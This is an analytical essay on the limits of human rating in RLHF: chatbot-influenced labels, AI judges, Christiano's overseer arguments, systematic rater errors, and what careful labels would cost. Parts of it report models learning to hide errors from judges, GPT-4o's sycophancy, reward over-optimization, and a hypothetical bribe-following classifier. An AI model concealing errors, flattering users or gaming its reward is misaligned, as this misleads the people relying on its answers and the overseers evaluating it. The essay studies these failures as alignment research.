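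The chatbots also affect how often the raters agree with each other. If the chatbots match real people 70% of the time and one another 95% of the time, two raters agree about 74% of the time overall. The judge now seems to match the raters better than they match one another, although it matches real people worse. A developer could reasonably but wrongly conclude from these figures that the judge is better than another rater.

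Correcting the figure requires knowing f, the share of labels that came from chatbots. A developer who guessed that f was 10% would calculate that the judge agreed with people 75.6% of the time, which is still too high. Published estimates of chatbot use range from under 1% to over 80%, and none is based on the developer's own raters.

Repeated rounds of training can make the problem worse. If a developer trains its next chatbot on these labels, and raters then use that chatbot, their next labels will resemble its ratings even more closely. Agreement among raters would rise each time without the labels becoming more accurate. If the models all rate confident answers above correct ones, fewer raters would disagree with those ratings.

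A similar problem can arise even when nobody cheats. OpenAI says it had already trained its Model Spec Ranker on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. People agreed with the ranker 80% of the time, but that agreement may partly reflect preferences it had learned from other people rather than the Spec itself. OpenAI could test this by reversing a rule in the ranker's copy of the Spec. If the rankings barely changed, the agreement would be weak evidence that the ranker was applying that rule.

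A developer can avoid this problem by using a standard that no similar model supplied. For code, it can use tests or planted bugs, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT. For factual claims, it can have specialists check the sources. For questions of taste, nothing can replace people's own reactions, so the developer would have to watch raters work without a chatbot. This supervision is expensive for 100,000 labels but feasible for the few hundred used to calibrate an AI judge.

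### The case for the AI judge

A calibrated AI judge may still do better than a hurried rater. It can read a 170-page rulebook for every item and relabel everything when a rule changes, and it doesn't depend on the work for income. Bai and colleagues add that written reasoning makes its decisions easier to inspect, though the exaggerated critiques in their own experiment are a reason for caution. The AI fact-checker in the DeepMind experiment outperformed the human majority on factual questions.

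A drawback of consistency is that the judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and an AI judge is right 80% of the time. The judge is more accurate than a single rater and slightly more accurate than a majority of three, which is right 78% of the time. But a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and asking the judge five times wouldn't help if it always repeated its answer. The group loses this advantage when raters share a mistake, such as trusting a confident tone.

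An AI judge that follows the rules every time also hides problems with them, because it produces no disagreement to investigate. If the rule about warmth leads to misleading medical answers, some human raters will break it and choose the blunt reply, and a policy team that investigates the disagreement may find out why. In Coyne's terms, the AI judge can extend the policy team's judgment, but its verdicts aren't evidence of what patients want.

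## Does the gap between the ideal and the actual overseer matter?

A developer that replaces raters with AI judges still checks the judges against people, so it needs good human judgment either way. The argument that current ratings fall short of what alignment theory requires has four steps:

1. An alignment proposal gives assurance only if the judgments it learns from have certain properties, such as accuracy, good faith and enough thought.
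2. Raters judge production models under conditions that don't secure those properties.
3. Nothing else in the training pipeline restores them.
4. So the assurance doesn't carry over to production models.

Assurance here means a reason, available in advance, to expect a system to behave well because of how it was trained. Production models might behave well without it, for instance because they learned good behavior from their training text. But their developers couldn't cite the theory of debate or of approval-directed agents as a reason to trust them. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises, and there are serious objections to each.

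### How good do the judgments have to be?

One objection to the first premise is Christiano's claim in *Approval directed agents* that a careless Hugh gets a lackadaisical Arthur, not a malicious one. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, has a motive to hide the problem from its users. Christiano thought the same principle sometimes applies to other mistakes, such as a developer misspecifying the whole rating process. He expected people to notice the mistake quickly unless Hugh "deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake".

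OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly supports Christiano, since the company noticed the model's sycophancy within days. But flattery is easy to see. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the judges unintentionally rewarded concealment by approving answers whose errors they couldn't see. These models weren't malicious in Christiano's sense, so that half of his claim may still hold. His claim that people would notice quickly fails when raters miss the fault, because their ratings go up as the model gets worse.

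Christiano (2021), in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, gave another reason to ask less of the overseer. He said that H, the human in amplification, makes few value judgments because the process H takes part in makes most of them. H doesn't have to be especially creative or wise, only to help build a process that responds sensibly to evidence. For example, someone can estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark by asking about its population, without any view on how people should live. Christiano also thought that most of H's likely errors wouldn't add up to a system that pursues large-scale aims of its own.

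This defence works better for amplification than for chatbot rating. The rater who compares the two emphysema answers weighs honesty against comfort in a single choice, and the reward model learns from it. Christiano's questioner argued similarly that in amplification, when H can reply in free text, every decision is implicitly a value judgment because H chooses what to mention and what to leave out.

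Another objection is that the proposals were designed for systems more capable than their overseers. As long as specialists can still spot a chatbot's mistakes, its developer can find and fix them by trial and error, and the lack of a theoretical assurance matters little. Christiano expected to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together, and he saw no need for an extremely wise overseer at first.

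But he also said that this plan requires the simple overseers to approve of moving to better ones and to recognise which changes are improvements. The users who liked the flattering GPT-4o might not have met these requirements. Developers' plans also connect today's ratings to later systems. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI described its goal as an aligned system that could help it "solve all other alignment problems". If raters' errors shape the system that does this research, they could affect its successors too.

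Researchers disagree about whether the actual overseer's errors are serious enough to matter. Defenders of RLHF say that a reward learned from human feedback can withstand more optimization than the hand-written rewards that came before it. They expect better feedback, debate and similar methods to let it withstand still more, though nobody knows whether that will be enough for AI systems to do most alignment research safely. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* uses a distinction from the researcher known as Davidad between relying on RLHF alone, as in ChatGPT, and using it as one part of a larger plan. Raters' errors threaten the first approach much more directly, since a larger plan may include something that catches them.

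The premise is true, but how much it matters depends on the system. A chatbot that writes poems can do without a theoretical assurance, but a system that does research its developers can't check needs one. The experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that this case is no longer distant, because their unaided panels were slightly less accurate than the AI model whose errors they were supposed to correct.

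### The overseer as a process

Christiano's 2021 reply also challenges the premise about working conditions. He told a questioner worried about H's motives that H isn't isolated from the world. He compared H's situation to that of contractors who already worked with developers, where people discuss the labelling process and the values it might reflect, contractors talk to the researchers designing the model, and everyone looks at the cases where they disagree. If some outputs tempt or distress the people judging them, the researchers can flag the model that produced them and coach the contractors.

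On this view, Hugh should be compared with the whole organisation, which may include specialists, reviewers and a policy team with plenty of time, rather than with one tired rater. Christiano agreed that contractors whose work nobody can monitor will sometimes be sloppy. He also said that systematic differences between what contractors do and what researchers want can easily make labels worse than random, but that researchers can monitor this. He thought such errors fell well short of making a system unsafe.

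The questioner accepted that an isolated human had been the wrong picture, but still saw a problem. A developer wants to convey some standard to the model, but actually conveys the output of a group of people trying to convey that standard. A capable model might learn about these people from the pattern of their errors. Suppose one of them thinks the direct answer isn't the most useful thing to tell someone, but gives it anyway "in order not to get thrown off the project". The model is then learning from someone who hides their real aims to keep their position, which is one of the behaviours alignment researchers most want to avoid teaching.

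This worry is speculative, and the questioner said it might disappear on closer inspection. It seems more serious when a model imitates people's written answers, as in amplification, than when it learns from their clicks, which reveal much less about their motives. But the situation it concerns is ordinary, since a rater who prefers the blunt emphysema answer risks removal for saying so.

The stronger reply to Christiano is that discussion of this kind, which did happen at OpenAI in 2022, is harder now that vendors stand between researchers and most raters. Developers still employ people with knowledge and time, but raters' questions often don't reach them. Surge's list of approved websites shows that a developer may not know which rules its raters follow.

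Christiano's reply is therefore best read as describing the conditions that would make the premise false. GDPval's review process came close to meeting them. A developer could show that its training labels come from a similar process, but the system cards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 don't describe one.

Christiano thought the more important question was whether a powerful system could produce outputs that make H behave badly, a problem that would be hard for any human. If he is right, Hugh would fail too, and closing the gap between raters and the ideal wouldn't provide the assurance. This is a reason to doubt the proposals themselves, but it doesn't show that present ratings are good enough.

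### Seconds or minutes

An online discussion in November 2022 shows how much people disagreed about what raters do. A critic of RLHF wrote that in practice it meant hiring Mechanical Turk workers to think "for like a few seconds" about each task. The critic thought the method left the hard part, deciding what to reward, almost entirely undefined.

One of the leaders of the WebGPT project called this description mostly wrong. They said that most of the challenge in practice was getting people to reward the right thing and to do it at sufficient scale. WebGPT's contractors were usually graduates and had a 17-page manual, as well as the trial and the ten minutes per comparison that Nakano and colleagues reported. Studies that used hastier labels generally did so because they were testing some other part of the method.

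The critic answered that this was exactly the arrangement they had meant, since many Mechanical Turk workers also have degrees and long instructions, and ten minutes is still a few minutes. The project leader replied that going from a few seconds of a crowdworker's time to what the team actually did took about a third of the work on WebGPT, or about two thirds counting the work on having the model cite its sources.

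The critic then apologised for having written "seconds" and agreed that a difference of two orders of magnitude was important. They now said that most RLHF used crowdworkers who had about half an hour of training and thought about each item for a few minutes. They said the correction hardly changed their overall answer, and they doubted that research into better feedback would change the basic problem.

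Both were partly right. The estimate that a team spent a third of its effort on label quality is good evidence that some researchers took it seriously, but weaker evidence about production. The project leader argued that data quality becomes important once people will use a model in the real world, which should mean that commercial raters get more time than experimental ones. The much shorter time limits at Google's suppliers in 2023 suggest otherwise, though those ratings may not have been training labels.

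The exchange also shows that whether a rater has enough time depends on the item. Ten minutes is plenty for the goldfish poems but far too little for a program with a subtle bug. A vendor that sets one limit for a whole batch leaves the least spare time for the items that need the most thought.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Even if many labels are bad, training might correct for them. Neural networks tolerate random mistakes well. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from twenty random labels for each correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any wrong one.

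Suppose images of a 7 get twenty random labels for every correct one, and the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits. Each digit then gets two random labels, and the correct label brings the 7 to three. With enough images, the network learns that 7 is the most common label. If raters' mistakes were random like this, a developer could make up for careless raters by buying more labels.

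*Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes an answer from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In the digit example, suppose that people often mistake a 7 for a 1, so that four of the twenty stray labels are 1s and the other sixteen fall evenly on the remaining nine digits. The 7 then has fewer than three labels and the 1 has four, so the network learns to classify the image as a 1. More data of the same kind makes it more confident in that label.

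The experiments in earlier sections favour Yudkowsky on this point, since Hosking and colleagues' judges missed far more errors when an answer sounded assertive than cautious. If 60% of raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, a developer that buys a hundred times as many labels will only measure that preference more precisely. The errors in OpenAI's summary labels looked mostly independent, but the researchers judged them by their own standard.

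Yudkowsky's larger claim was that systematic errors lead to disaster, but this doesn't follow from the errors alone. A small bias in the ratings might cause only a small loss of quality, depending partly on what the model learns from the labels. In 2015 Christiano imagined a video classifier that receives a clip showing only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". Two systems could agree on every ordinary clip but differ on this one. A system that has learned what apples look like wouldn't call it an apple, but a system that has learned to predict the label a person would give might do so if it expected the person to take the bribe.

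A reward model resembles the second system, because it is trained to predict raters' choices. Pessimists add that a language model's pretraining includes a great deal of text about how to persuade and mislead people, so the model should learn raters' weaknesses easily. Optimists reply that pretraining also gave the model most of its abilities, and that training on feedback changes it only slightly. They also point out that developers can study these failures now, while the models are still weak enough that mistakes can be corrected.

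The optimists' best evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, in which they varied the penalty for moving away from the original model. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less. The most heavily optimized model filled its summaries with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". A developer can therefore limit the damage by keeping the penalty strong and asking people to check the results.

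Human checking protects against reward model mistakes that raters can see, but not against errors they miss, since the people checking would miss them too. In a test like the summary project's, a penalty that allowed more confident falsehoods could look like the best setting.

Other parts of the pipeline do better. A confident tone doesn't affect the result when a program runs code or checks a calculation. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct, the models misled judges far less. So the claim that nothing restores the missing properties is false where a developer has a good test, and weaker where specialists can check facts against sources. It holds best for answers that only human judgment can assess, such as how to speak to a smoker with damaged lungs.

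AI judges and rubrics help only as far as someone has checked them against good judgments, and researchers outside the vendors give that checking little attention. *Data quality for alignment*, an entry in a review of the field, estimates that 20 to 50 full-time researchers work on making human preference data more reliable. OpenAI alone reportedly had more than 10,000 people doing rating work in 2026.

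### Hugh's hours with the same guidelines

A thought experiment helps show which problems more time would fix. In it, every rater gets three hours for each comparison, roughly what Christiano had in mind for Hugh, but the guidelines, reviewers and pay stay the same.

Some labels would improve if raters had more time. Suppose a rater compares two gently worded answers about emphysema, one of which claims that the air sacs grow back. In five minutes the rater might miss the error, but in three hours they could read about the disease and find it. Raters would still miss some errors, since OpenAI's contractors missed planted bugs even in long reviews, and a rater without medical training may misunderstand what they read.

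With the original pair, the rater is sure after three hours that the blunt answer is accurate and that the gentle one could mislead the smoker. The guidelines still require them to choose the gentle one, so the developer pays for three hours of thought and gets the same label a five-minute rater would give.

Extra time might even make labels follow the rules more closely, because raters could look up every relevant page of a long rulebook. If the policy team writes wise rules, this is an improvement, and the raters extend its judgment as Coyne describes. But then the policy team is the real overseer, and it wrote its rule about warmth for thousands of answers it had never seen. The raters can spend three hours on this pair, but they can't act on their conclusion if it conflicts with a rule that only the policy team can change.

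The raters' incentives would also stay the same. A rater whose pay depends on matching the reviewer could use the three hours to predict the reviewer's verdict more accurately.

### The same raters without guidelines

The other experiment keeps the raters and the few minutes they are given but removes the guidelines. The developer also has to remove the reviewers, or at least stop them from scoring raters on their verdicts, because otherwise raters would replace the written rules with guesses about each reviewer's preferences. The developer could still repeat some items to catch raters who answer at random.

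Raters who liked the blunt answer could now choose it. If six in ten did, the policy team would learn that its rule on warmth conflicts with many people's judgment, which it couldn't have learned from raters who simply followed the rule. It would have to ask those who chose the blunt answer whether they had spotted the medical error or just disliked long answers.

Other labels would get worse. Hurried raters would still miss false claims, and without instructions to check sources they might miss more. They would also agree with each other less, as the people without detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's 2022 project used a fairly similar arrangement and had both problems.

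The developer would also lose a clear standard to defend. It could no longer justify a gentle answer by citing its published policy and could say only that some contractors liked the answer.

More time therefore mainly improves accuracy, while removing guidelines mainly changes whose judgment the label records. How much each matters depends on the proposal. A debate judge has to follow the argument and put truth above prior belief, so time and freedom from a reviewer's expectations matter more than the judge's personal tastes. Leike and colleagues' reward modeling depends on the user's intentions, which a rater can't learn just by having more time.

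With both changes, a rater could think for hours and say what they conclude. These conditions would be much like Hugh's, but Hugh was rating his own agent, while the rater would be deciding how a chatbot should talk to a smoker they have never met.

### What three hours would cost

A developer can at least pay for raters' time. The table uses a rate of $50 an hour for each judgment and a full-time year of 2,000 hours. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports that OpenAI paid $50 an hour to some raters it recruited through a Facebook group.

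| What people judge | Judgments | Cost at five minutes each | Cost at three hours each | Years of work at three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large set of comparisons | 1,000,000 | $4.2 million | $150 million | 1,500 |
| Every answer in the small training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | 153,600 | $640,000 | $23 million | 230 |
| One task for each of InstructGPT's comparison prompts | 33,000 | $140,000 | $5 million | 50 |
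| Bai and colleagues' test of an AI judge | 438 | $1,800 | $66,000 | 0.7 |

These figures cover wages but not vendors' fees, and they depend heavily on the hourly rate. At the $15 an hour that the median American data worker earned, a million three-hour judgments would cost $45 million. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming* reports that Handshake advertises up to $500 an hour for experts, in listings not explicitly tied to OpenAI. At that rate the same judgments would cost $1.5 billion, if enough such experts existed.

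At $50 an hour, the million judgments would cost about $150 million, a large but not impossible sum. Mercor would pay its contractors that much in 75 days if it pays them $2 million a day. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* put the cost of ChatGPT's original dataset at about $1 million, which at the same hourly rate would buy 240,000 five-minute judgments or fewer than 7,000 three-hour ones. It also argued that raters' systematic errors persist at $50 an hour. It didn't test this, but Ho and colleagues found that bonuses help only when extra effort can improve the result, which lends the claim some support.

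The WebGPT project leader thought developers would accept spending upwards of 1% of a model's training cost on alignment data. At 1%, $150 million would suit a $15 billion training run, and the five-minute version would suit a run of about $420 million. A developer with a smaller budget would have to choose between many quick labels and fewer careful ones, or mix them.

The number of careful labels a developer needs is an open question. The same researcher listed reasons it might fall. Larger models learn a task from fewer examples, and quality may matter only in the last few rounds of training. A model that already understands what people mean by good behaviour might need very little data to learn to aim for it. The researcher also gave reasons the number might stay high. Reinforcement learning is slow because a reward carries so little information, and harder, more specialised tasks will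 need more detailed instruction. Telling a model exactly how people will evaluate it would save labels but might make the evaluation easier to exploit.

Another researcher in that discussion hoped to get by with a few hundred hours of human feedback, when typical projects used thousands. At three hours per judgment, three hundred hours would cover only a hundred judgments and cost $15,000. With so few, a developer could put every case in front of specialists, patients and critics, and publish the reasons for each decision. The WebGPT project leader suggested involving the public in the choice of each example, which would also begin to answer who has the standing to decide. Choosing the hundred cases would then be most of the work, because the model would have to generalise from them to everything else people ask.
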